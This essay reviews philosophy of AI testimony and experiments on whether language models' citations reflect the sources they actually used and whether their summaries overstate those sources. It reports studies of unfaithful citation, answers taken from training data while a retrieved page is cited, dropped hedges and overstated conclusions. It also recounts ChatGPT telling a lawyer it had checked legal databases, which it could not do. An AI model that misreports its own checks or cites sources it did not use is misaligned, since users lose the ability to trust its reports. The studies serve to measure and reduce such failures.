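In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) start from the premise that machines cannot be morally responsible. They adopt Robert Brandom's view that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but cannot really mean it because the child doesn't understand that this is a reason to grab a favourite toy and run. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machines do not testify,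 and that a machine's output can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for that output. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly concludes that people assess a machine's outputs by human norms, but the machine takes no part in holding anyone to those norms.

The requirement that somebody accept responsibility seems too strong for simple instruments. A sailor who has compared an abandoned weather station with her own instruments for a year has good reason to believe its next reading, even if its owner has disclaimed all responsibility. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that she has accepted responsibility by relying on it. If that reply works, it also makes it too easy for the makers of assistants to shift responsibility to users. OpenAI, for example, advises users to open the cited page, which leaves at least some of the responsibility with a user who asked because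 she did not know the answer.

A forum post, *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), frames the complaint in terms of reputation. A person who asserts something stakes some reputation on it. Others can keep track of how often she is right and ask her what she meant. A company's reputation depends on its product as a whole and will hardly suffer if one wrong answer makes a user miss a bus. A user can ask an assistant a follow-up question, but the reply is newly generated text and may not explain how the system produced the first answer.

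People can also use AI systems to make assertions on their behalf, which Butlin and Viebahn call proxy assertions. If the bus company put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about timetables, a passenger could reasonably treat the answers as the company's and complain to it about a wrong one. The same answer in an AI Overview would not be the bus company's assertion, even with a link to its timetable, because the company did not authorise anyone to speak for it.

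### Asking whom to ask

Hanna Gunn and Michael Lynch compare consulting Google to asking someone whom to ask. On their account, a search engine directs the user to the people who wrote the pages, and those people testify and are responsible for what they wrote. The user needs to trust each writer, but needs the search engine only to be good at finding them.

A search engine actively influences what people believe through the order of its results, especially as many people look only at the top few. If it sent each user to a random page instead, its users would rely on the pages' authors just as much, but it would be less useful. Similarly, a friend who hands over a pile of articles on climate change with the best on top has asserted nothing about the climate, but has influenced what the reader will think about it.

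Regina Rini uses the term "bent testimony" for sharing a news story on social media. Other users take the sharer to be vouching for the story, though people disagree about whether sharing is endorsing. Other philosophers have extended the term to search rankings. A user who reads only the top results treats their position as a recommendation, but it is unclear whether a high rank means that a page is true or just relevant, and Google has described its rankings both ways. If the top page is wrong, its author is at fault for the claim, and the search company can say it never endorsed the page.

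That excuse doesn't apply to the sentences in an AI Overview, because they state claims outright. The links underneath still work much like search results.

John Greco presented four models of how generative AI might produce knowledge or pass it on at the same UC Irvine conference. He calls them the External Instrument, Artificial Agent, Extended Agent and Group Agent models. The names suggest, respectively, a gauge, a speaker in its own right, an extension of the user's mind, and a group like the United Nations commission whose members had divided up the research. Greco suggests that different models may suit different technologies. This seems right, and a single page of results may need several models. A temperature taken from a weather station is an instrument's reading, a quoted sentence is its author's testimony, and a list of links is advice about whom to ask. A paragraph that combines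 four web pages is none of these, though it may look the same as the other results.

### Checking a chatbot as one would check a website

Whether or not assistants testify, people have to decide which ones to rely on. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) compares this to choosing among human experts, and calls the machines "pseudoexperts". Magnus considers five methods for judging claims found online, and argues that they don't work well on chatbots.

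The most obvious way to judge a source is to ask whether it is an authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be one, because it has a model of what people write but no independent connection to the world they write about. A chatbot that had learned chess from commentary as well as games might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or respond with a story about Bobby Fischer. Readers also judge a source by its style. People who write like physicists usually know some physics, but a chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge.

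A reader can also consider whether a claim is plausible, which still works for rejecting claims. ChatGPT told Magnus that the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which a reader can doubt because Popper and Lewis aren't in the name. But plausibility is a poor reason to accept a chatbot's claim, because the chatbot doesn't distinguish between asserting and guessing. Testing it on questions she can already answer can mislead her too. ChatGPT explained a related argument fairly well and then got the thesis badly wrong. Finally, she can consult several sources. Asking several chatbots adds little, according to Magnus, and there seems to be no point in asking a chatbot if she is going to consult ordinary sources as well.

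Magnus's own examples come from ChatGPT 3.5, and the article's most notorious case dates from 2023, when a judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked whether the cases were real, and ChatGPT replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not do. Magnus says that genuine citation involves consulting sources. Part of the argument no longer applies to assistants that use retrieval, because they do consult sources.

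Visible citations help most with authority, because a hospital can be an authority even if the assistant cannot. But the user benefits only if the cited page supports the assistant's sentence, and she has to open the page to check. The page's author may also have sincerely asserted the claim, which gives her a better reason to accept it if it is plausible. Citations don't make style more informative, and may make it less so, since a row of links also makes a text look well researched. Several links are not several independent opinions, because one system chose them all. Magnus asks why anyone would consult the chatbot as well as ordinary sources, and citations provide an answer, because the chatbot can find those sources.

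A citation can also be wrong in a way that is harder for the user to catch. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) discusses legal research tools that cite real cases for claims the cases do not support. A lawyer can reject an invented case once she finds that it doesn't exist, but with a real case she has to read the passage, work out whether it states the court's ruling or only a non-binding remark, check that it is still good law, and compare it with the tool's sentence. Most people who ask an assistant a legal question don't have the training to do this.

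When a model answers from its training, there may be no source left to check. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model learns from human testimony but lacks the standing of someone who testifies. It predicts that training preserves general patterns in what people write better than who wrote something, the exact words, or the reasons to doubt it. This has not been measured there, but it fits the unsourced instruction to keep a child awake.

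Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, explain why users may fail to notice any of this. Most users cannot see what data a chatbot learned from or how its algorithm works. But it is so easy to use that they stop noticing it as a tool, and its conversational manner can make it feel like a "quasi-other", something between an object and a person. Together, these make it difficult for users to match their trust to how often the chatbot is right. The user lacks the information that would tell her when to be careful, and nothing in the conversation alerts her, including a citation, unless she follows it. In March 2023 one of the researchers asked when the Mona Lisa was painted. Google's search summary gave 1503, and ChatGPT gave 1802. Someone who knew nothing about Leonardo could not have told from the wording which to believe.

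### One intermediary among many

A walker who names a plant and a teacher who explains evolution are both intermediaries between experts and everyone else. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that the public's trust in science depends on many such people, who contest one another's claims, and that AI should join them rather than be placed above them to decide what is true.

The argument concerns AI that filters misinformation, and its main premise is that verifying such a filter is circular. To know that the filter is reliable, its designers must know that the claims it removed were misleading, which requires them to trust the filter already or have some other way to find out. They can test only a small sample of its decisions, and agreement among experts helps less than it seems to, because experts are most likely to agree on the easier questions. The remaining errors come to light when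 other people object to them.

A user who asks an assistant to check its own answer, as the fined lawyer did, risks the same circularity. Asking a second assistant is better only if the two make different mistakes, and they may well have learned from much the same text. The user can avoid the problem when she can check the facts herself. She can read the time of the last bus on the sign at the stop, but she cannot run her own trial of a drug. For claims she cannot check, a pharmacist who disagrees with the assistant is valuable even if the pharmacist is sometimes wrong, because the disagreement gives her a reason to look further.

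This account makes a whole community responsible for catching errors, but in practice, intermediaries' challenges to one another help only people who hear from more than one of them. Someone who reads one summary and stops doesn't benefit from the pharmacist's objection. The arrangement would also fail if the pharmacist had looked up the answer with the same assistant.

### Pointing and rewriting

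Whether an assistant testifies affects how much the user has to trust the assistant itself. If it lists pages, or quotes a passage and names the author, the author is responsible for the words. The user mainly needs reason to think that the assistant searches competently and hasn't hidden pages with opposing views. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, describes traditional web search in roughly this way. A ranked list showed competing views and their origins, and users compared them themselves, whereas a conversational system searches, weighs and combines sources before users see anything.

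When the assistant rewrites what its sources say, the user depends on it for much more than finding good pages. She needs reason to think it kept the conditions attached to the original claims, credited the right page and drew only conclusions that the pages support. Someone who regards the assistant as an instrument will want a track record for these tasks, since a record of finding good pages doesn't show that it does them well. Someone who thinks testimony needs a responsible speaker will want to know which person or company is responsible for the new sentence.

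An assistant that could only quote its cited pages would still not be safe, because it could quote Alder Hey's advice to a parent the advice was not written for. But it would not have told a parent to keep her child awake.

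## Experiments on whether models use the documents they cite

A model can answer from its training and then cite a page that gives the same answer. Suppose an assistant gives 10:40 pm as the time of the last bus and links to the bus company's timetable, which lists the same time. Opening the link confirms the time, but it doesn't show whether the model got it from that page or had already learned it in training from an old copy of the timetable.

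Researchers therefore change the documents and see how the answer and its citations change. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of their 2024 paper, give two conditions for a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or at least arrive at it in another way. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citations should stay the same as long as the answer does. They tested only the second condition, because they thought testing the first would require a better understanding of models' internal workings than current methods provide.

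### Planting words in other passages

The test used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained specifically to write answers grounded in documents. The questions were 1,444 real user questions that Wikipedia can answer. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five Wikipedia passages and marks which words rest on which passages. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answers "Carl Weathers" and cites passages 1 and 2.
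2. The researchers copy the cited words to the end of a passage that doesn't support the claim. In this example, "Carl Weathers" goes at the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage among its documents.
4. If the same statement reappears, the researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for it.

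Command R+ cited the Nixon passage, along with the two it had cited before. How often this happened depended heavily on which passages the researchers added the words to. The model cited 116 of 936 passages (12%) taken from unrelated questions, and 273 of 476 (57%) that it had judged relevant but had not originally cited. For passages it had already cited for some other statement, the rate was 55%.

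"Up to 57%" is how often one model cited a passage after researchers had added words from the model's own answer to that passage. The test did not measure how many of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful. The paper's abstract blurs this distinction by describing up to 57% of citations as lacking faithfulness, although its conclusion correctly refers to insertions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the figure as a rate for citations in current RAG systems generally.

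The 57% figure also excludes about a third of the altered passages, because the researchers could compare citations only when the original statement reappeared. If the model cited none of the excluded passages, the rate over all 702 would be 39%.

Citing the altered passage also doesn't show that the answer came from training. The model could have read the actor's name in passage 1, cited that passage, and then added the Nixon passage because the name appeared there too. In that case, the added citation would be bad, but the answer would still have come from the documents. When given only an altered passage, the model produced the original statement in 14–21% of cases, although Wallat and colleagues had expected almost none. The answer may have come from training, or the planted words may have hinted at it.

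### A reproduction with a lower estimate

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and required exactly one citation per sentence. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the article about Ledger was still among its passages.

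They argue that the original test lacked a control, since it did not measure how often the model would have cited the same passage without the planted words. So they ran each case with the words removed and subtracted that rate. Their main measure used retrieved passages that the original answer had not cited. For these, the control rate is zero by design, because removing the words restores the original prompt, and the model, which always chose the most probable next word, repeats its original answer. For passages from unrelated questions, they had to measure the control rate, and models cited 17 of 7,625.

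The control makes a large difference when the researchers plant the words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. The model cited 79–90% of these passages somewhere in its new answer, but it cited all of them when nothing had been planted. It cited only 11–20% of them for the sentence in question, nearly all because of the planted words.

On the question set that both studies used, the main estimate fell from 57% to 14%. The control can't explain the drop, because its rate was zero and subtracting it left the estimate unchanged. Khan and Bhuyan kept the cases in which the wording changed, which probably lowers the rate somewhat. The citation format may also matter, because Command R+ could add an altered passage to its existing citations, whereas Qwen had to drop its original one. But the format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the rates for passages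 from unrelated questions were similar in the two studies, at 12% and 10.8%. The choice of passages may be more important. Wallat and colleagues used uncited passages that Command R+ had identified as relevant, while Khan and Bhuyan used any retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. The studies also used different models, and neither study separates these causes.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model to search, read and answer. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model's correct answers. The table gives the percentage of claims for which each model cited the passage with the planted words.

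| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The headline figure of one unfaithful citation in seven matches the results for two of the three Wikipedia sets. Like the 57% figure, it is a rate for altered passages, not for ordinary citations.

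None of the agents was clearly better than the base model, and R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth. The study would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so training might have had a smaller benefit that it missed. The result is not surprising, because the agents' rewards did not depend on whether they cited the right passage. However, the researchers switched off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same five passages, which made the comparison fair but left the agents working in an unfamiliar way. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model. Agents might cite differently when they choose the documents themselves.

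Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another explanation for their results. They had told the models to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the planted words of the claim. The models could have been following that instruction, though clumsily, when they cited it. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

### Changing a fact in the documents

Planting words shows that a citation can be wrong, but not whether the answer came from training. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this more directly in *Cited but Unused*, with a setup like the one Wallat and colleagues had left untested. They took a number, often a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and its passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the new answer contained the false number, the model had taken it from the passages.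 If it still contained the original, they concluded that the number came from memory, meaning what the model had learned in training.

When the year in passages about the first iPhone was changed to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered that the phone was released on June 29, 1967. But when 1866 was put into passages about the Seljuk Empire, the same model answered that the empire began in 1037, the original date, and cited two of the altered passages.

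Six open models were each asked 800 questions. Among the claims that the test could classify, the share that came from the model's memory rather than the passages was 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters. It was 8.2% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 13.3% for the 14-billion one. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the highest share, 15.7%, nearly double that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. The two smallest models often gave no citations at all. In the other four, 89–100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, a rate similar to that for claims from the passages.

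A model that learned a fact in training may not rely on it when a document contradicts it. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value for 220 of the claims. When given the altered passages, it followed them for 191 of those 220.

The rates depend on how the researchers run the test. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when a date was moved by 2–5 years and 16.3% when it was moved by 120–200 years. The test therefore partly measures how implausible the false date is, and a model that rejects an absurd date is behaving sensibly. An early version of the test changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to be answering from memory. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

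The largest Qwen model often repeated a false claim from the passages but warned that it might be wrong, which is more useful than either following the passages or ignoring them. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the false year, 2029, but added that this could be an error in the information it had received. It did this in 140 cases, about a quarter of the total, whereas the smaller models almost never did. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages, but three human judges who reviewed a sample often classed them as coming from memory.

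Programs that check whether a passage supports a sentence could not distinguish the claims made from memory from the rest. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. That is plausible for ordinary use but doesn't fit their own experiment well, because for Qwen2.5-7B none of the passages cited for claims from memory contained the number in the answer. The checker missed a wrong number that a person who compared 1037 with 1866 would probably have caught. In ordinary use, where the page and the model's training usually agree, even a careful person would find no mismatch.

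The researchers also tried to detect claims the model made from memory by comparing its word probabilities with and without the documents. This worked better, but on the main question set more than half of the warnings would have been false.

### Looking inside a model

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the highest rate in Abbas and colleagues' test, decides to cite. They gave the model the same question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied some of the numbers the model computes internally from one run into the other, to measure which numbers made it more likely to start a citation instead of ending the sentence.

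One document stated that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the question asked for Uganda's capital. An early part of the model matched the word "Uganda" in the document with the same word in the question. Copying the numbers the model had computed for the question's "Uganda" from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded identically in both. The numbers for the answer word should have been among the most important if citing depended on having taken the answer from the document, but they were not.

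The researchers also made the parts of the model involved in citing 20% stronger, which restored more than 90% of missing citations and had a negligible effect on whether the answers were correct. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering and depend on shortcuts such as matching names. Their evidence that the processes are separate is indirect, because they did not trace how the model produces its answers, and the two may well overlap. They studied only one model, mostly with a single document at a time.

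Matching names could help explain the pattern in Command R+'s citations. An uncited passage that the model had judged relevant probably already mentioned the film or person in the question, whereas Nixon's speech did not. Nobody has examined Command R+'s internals to check this.

### When a document has an author's name

In the doctoral thesis *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, Abolghasemi (2026) tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral on questions whose answer appeared in just one passage. Each passage carried a label saying that a human or a language model had written it. If a model cited a passage only because it had used its contents, these labels should make little difference to which passage it cited.

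In one comparison, humans had written all the passages and only the labels changed. Llama 3 cited the passage with the answer for 77.6% of questions when that passage was labelled as human-written and the others as machine-written, and for 69.6% when the labels were reversed. For GPT-4, the figures were 74.0% and 70.6%. Llama 3's share of correct answers changed much less than its citations did, and GPT-4's hardly changed. Labelling passages with invented personal names instead of the word "human" also made citations of them more likely.

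Overall, adding information about authors changed the quality of citations by 3% to 18%. The study first appeared in 2024, as *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, so the models it tested are old. But *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects from publishers' names. It gave twelve models news stories with the same content under different outlets' names. Several models consistently preferred certain outlets, and telling them to disregard the source mostly failed.

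Stored information about the user can have an even larger effect. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six models about the 2026 US midterm elections and kept the search results the same. When the stored information included a preference for a particular publisher, that publisher was 33–39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three cited sources. These citations may still be faithful, because the model may have used the preferred publisher's article. But a user who sees her favourite newspaper at the top may assume it is there because of the evidence rather than her stored preference.

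### Whether faithfulness matters to the user

Once a passenger has opened the link and confirmed that the timetable gives 10:40, the timetable is her evidence, so it may not matter to her whether the model read the time there or remembered it.

When a cited page supports the claim, a reader who checks it may be misled about how the assistant works, but not about what the page says. Khan and Bhuyan think the problem is worse than this. They argue that an unfaithful citation defeats a careful reader's check, because she opens the passage, finds the claim's wording and is reassured. Their own example doesn't support their argument. A careful reader who opened the plot summary of a Batman cartoon would find four stray words at the end and wonder why the assistant had cited it.

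The problem is worse for a user who never opens the link. She has to assume that the page supports the sentence, most naturally because she thinks the sentence came from the page. If the model instead wrote the sentence from its training and then chose a page by matching names, that reason is gone. The page may still support the sentence, and how often cited pages do so in deployed systems is a separate question. But the citation makes the answer look more dependent on the bus company's timetable than it was.

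This dependence matters most for information that changes, such as timetables, prices and medical guidance, and less for stable facts such as the capital of Germany. Suppose the company moves its last bus from 10:40 to 10:10. A model that takes its times from the page will change its answer, but a model that answers from training may keep giving 10:40 while linking to a page that now lists 10:10. A passenger who checked the link last month would have found that it matched the answer, and so would have had no warning. Abbas and colleagues' test detects this kind of failure by changing the page deliberately.

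Following the page is not always better, though. The model that gave 1967 as the year of the first iPhone was using its documents faithfully but got the date wrong, while the model that kept the right date for the Seljuk Empire gave a true answer with an unfaithful citation. Agreement between a model's training and a page it found separately could even be a little extra evidence for a claim, unless the training text came from the same page. When the two agree, it may not be possible to tell which produced the answer, because either would have been enough alone.

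An assistant could avoid much of this by stating where each claim came from. Wallat and colleagues suggest listing "model memory" as a source when an answer comes from training. A passenger who saw that label beside a bus time would know to check the timetable. But this requires a reliable way to tell which claims came from memory, and the many false warnings in Abbas and colleagues' experiment suggest that nobody has one yet. Reporting a conflict between the page and the model's training, as the largest Qwen model sometimes did, looks more practical.

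### What the tests cannot show about commercial assistants

Apart from Command R+, the models in the tests of planted words and altered facts had 14 billion parameters or fewer. They also received a few short passages that researchers had chosen. Commercial assistants choose their own searches, often over several rounds, and their makers don't fully disclose how they select pages or attach citations. Readers therefore can't assume that the percentages from the tests apply to commercial assistants.

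Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, which might mean that the biggest commercial models do so even more. But the 14-billion-parameter model was also the only one that regularly pointed out false values, so a still larger model might report more conflicts instead of silently ignoring the page. The prompt also affects how often a model answers from memory. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 5.4% with no worked examples to 12.6% with four, and outsiders seldom know the full instructions that a commercial assistant receives.

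In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, with logs of the pages the assistants had retrieved. They also ran models from the same companies on a common set of questions. Across the two settings, between 14% and 53% of the claims from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok matched a page that the assistant had retrieved but not cited, and matched no page that it had cited. An assistant may therefore use a page without crediting it. But a match can't establish where a claim came from, because the claim may have come from training whether or not the matching page was cited.

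Outsiders could learn more by running a company's model in their own system with fixed search results, as Hagar's method allows, and changing a fact in those results. That would test the model without the company's search engine and instructions. To test the finished assistant this way, they would have to change the web pages it retrieves, which they can do only for pages they control.

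## Experiments on what summaries change

An assistant can use and cite the right page and still make a stronger claim than the page does. Suppose a manufacturer writes on its website, "This weedkiller is safe for dogs once it dries", and the assistant writes, "This weedkiller is safe for dogs". The manufacturer never claimed that the weedkiller was safe while wet, but a user who skims the linked page will see the words "safe for dogs" and may not notice the difference.

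The table gives invented examples of five ways in which a summary can overstate its sources.

| Change | On the page | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualifier | This weedkiller is safe for dogs once it dries. | This weedkiller is safe for dogs. |
| Result about one sample turned into a general rule | The 84 nurses in our trial made fewer mistakes on nights when they took a nap. | Nurses make fewer mistakes when they nap. |
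| Past finding stated as a present fact | In June 2023 the lake was clean enough for swimming. | The lake is clean enough for swimming. |
| Lost hedge | The rash may be a reaction to the detergent. | The rash is a reaction to the detergent. |
| Disagreement merged into one view | One trial found that the tea helped people sleep. Another found no effect. | Trials show that the tea helps people sleep. |

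Checking only whether the source supports a sentence can miss these changes, because the source does contain most of what the sentence says. For *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators compared 223 AI-written statements about research papers' contributions with the papers. They rated 91.7% of the statements fully supported and none unsupported. Studies that look specifically for changes in the strength of claims report less reassuring results.

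### Turning one study's result into a general rule

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025, *Royal Society Open Science*) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the texts they summarized. The summaries came from ten models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Most covered abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 covered full medical articles.

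Two researchers coded the conclusions of every text. They called a text's conclusions "generalized" if any of them did one of these things:

- described a whole category without a number or a word such as "many";
- reported a result in the present tense;
- recommended an action.

Linguists call the first kind of sentence a generic. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events" and warns that different audiences can interpret such sentences differently. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and mostly agreed with the first two.

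One abstract concluded that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide, at either of two strengths, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease. The summary omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, and added the claim that the drug was safe.

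Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalized conclusion. The next table gives the number of summaries that contained one, first when the researchers asked only for a summary and then when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. A dash means they did not test that combination.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
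| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Most of the changes broadened the conclusions. With the simple request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of three. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in the study's main analysis.

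Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model tested both with and without that instruction, except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively suggest that the instruction worked like telling somebody not to think of a pink elephant. The instruction also did not mention scope, tense or hedging, and more specific instructions have done better in later experiments. Minimizing the randomness of the models' output also helped, but many chatbots do not let users change that setting.

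The researchers measured only whether a summary went beyond its original, not whether the evidence justified the broader claim, so these figures are not error rates. They counted, for example, DeepSeek's statement that "bariatric surgery is associated with" fewer cancers, where the abstract had "was associated", though few readers would understand the two differently.

### Overstatement in 2026 systems

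Nobody seems to have repeated this test on 2026 models. The nearest successor, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), studied long reports with citations. It defines "smoothing" as drawing a conclusion more decisive than the cited documents allow. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searched them for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A model then scored the smoothing from 1 (none) to 5.

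The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. On the largest of their four question sets, the share scoring 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, because a human annotator gave 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the scoring model had scored that way. Two annotators gave identical scores 58% of the time.

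In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summarizing science, but in the newer test both Claude models overstated their sources about twice as often as the two OpenAI models. The tasks are too different to show that Claude has become worse, but the 2025 recommendation is no longer a reliable guide to choosing an assistant.

One report claimed that a method for training AI on several institutions' data "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between their data, while strictly preserving privacy. The papers it cited showed that the method reduced the problem and that attacks on privacy remained possible. Other reports concluded that techniques researchers had tested separately would work together, much as the assistant did with the theatre's and the bus company's times.

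Some of this may happen because the systems read little of what they cite. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and otherwise worked from search snippets, typically about 585 characters long. Sonnet 5 opened 2%. A snippet may contain a study's main result without the limitations that come later in the article.

Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave both models the full text of the documents they had cited. For Sonnet 5, this reduced the share of materially smoothed conclusions from 61% to 51%. Instructing it to match each claim to its evidence, without providing the full documents, reduced the share to 44%, and doing both reduced it to 25%. For Luna, doing both reduced the share from 29% to 12%. The improved reports were longer but contained slightly fewer main conclusions, and they often kept the same central message and added its limitations.

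### Lost hedges

Doctors use words such as "possible" and "likely" to tell colleagues how strong the evidence for a diagnosis is. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested whether models keep these words. They collected 1,200 clinical documents and marked 9,184 phrases that showed how certain the writer was about a condition. Three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, then summarized the documents for other clinicians and rewrote them in plain language for patients.

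The models mentioned between 33% and 55% of the marked conditions. When they did mention one, they kept the original degree of certainty in 34–46% of cases, turned it into a definite statement in 38–45%, and made it less certain in about 2% or fewer. About a third of the marked phrases were plain negatives such as "no pneumonia", which contain no hedge, so these rates do not measure lost hedges alone.

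Telling the models to preserve uncertain statements helped. In the summaries for clinicians, the share with the right degree of certainty rose from 43–46% to 56–63%. Unfortunately, it rose less in the versions for patients, from 34–39% to 43–48%, and patients are less able than clinicians to notice that a diagnosis has become too definite.

Misunderstanding hedges doesn't seem to be the main reason the models drop them. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly which of five levels of certainty a phrase expressed, it answered correctly 78% of the time, though it often confused "probable" with "possible".

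Summaries preserve some kinds of hedges better than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined summaries of Japanese YouTube videos about medicine. Summarizing removed many of the speakers' conversational hedges, while formal expressions of uncertainty became relatively more prominent. A summary of a hesitant speaker could therefore read like an expert's measured judgement.

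### When the retrieved pages disagree

When retrieved pages disagree, a good answer depends on why. If pages give different numbers of countries that recognize same-sex marriage because some pages are old, the answer should use the newest figure. If they disagree about whether fasting benefits people with diabetes, the answer should describe the disagreement.

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, collected 458 questions with web search results and had experts identify the kind of conflict, if any, among the results. They checked whether models' answers handled any conflict appropriately. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, did so for 36% of questions on which opinions or research findings conflicted, compared with 74–83% of the other questions. Its failed answers presented one view, or several with a strong bias towards one. Yet across all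 the questions, the search results supported 96% of its factual sentences, so a reader checking them one by one would usually have found nothing wrong.

The model was better at describing disagreements when the researchers directed it to look for them. Its success rate on the conflicting questions rose to 73% when it first had to identify the kind of conflict, and to 88% when they told it the kind. But when the pages agreed, its failed answers often expressed doubt or offered alternatives that the question didn't need.

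Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) found in *ConflictScore* that newer models also had trouble with disagreements. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B wrote short reports from passages that contradicted one another. Between 50% and 56% of the claims in these reports were supported by at least one passage and contradicted by another. Detailed instructions to hedge and point out conflicts hardly changed this rate for GPT-5.4 Mini, and the rate for Qwen3 rose slightly.

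However, the measure can give a bad score to a report that presents both sides, because it counts each side's claim as a separate contested claim. Liu and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why the instructions seemed to have so little effect. Cattan and colleagues judged whole answers, which is closer to what a reader sees, so their finding that guidance helps is probably more reliable.

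Models can also give too much weight to the number of pages on each side. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After being told that its sources conflicted, it switched to the wrong answer because several pages stated that chewing was illegal. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) found that the standard methods it tested did worse as the number of documents supporting each answer became more uneven. Locke's warning about writers who repeat one witness applies here, since several pages on the larger side may have copied the same mistake.

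### How much authority survives a stronger claim

A source's credibility supports only the claim it made, at the strength it made it. The dulaglutide trial is good evidence about blood sugar over 26 weeks, but most of the evidence that the drug is safe and effective for young people in general would have to come from elsewhere.

A broader claim is also usually more likely to be false. If a weedkiller is safe for dogs whether wet or dry, it is safe for them when dry, so the broader claim can never be more probable than the narrower one. It is usually less probable, because the weedkiller might be harmful when wet.

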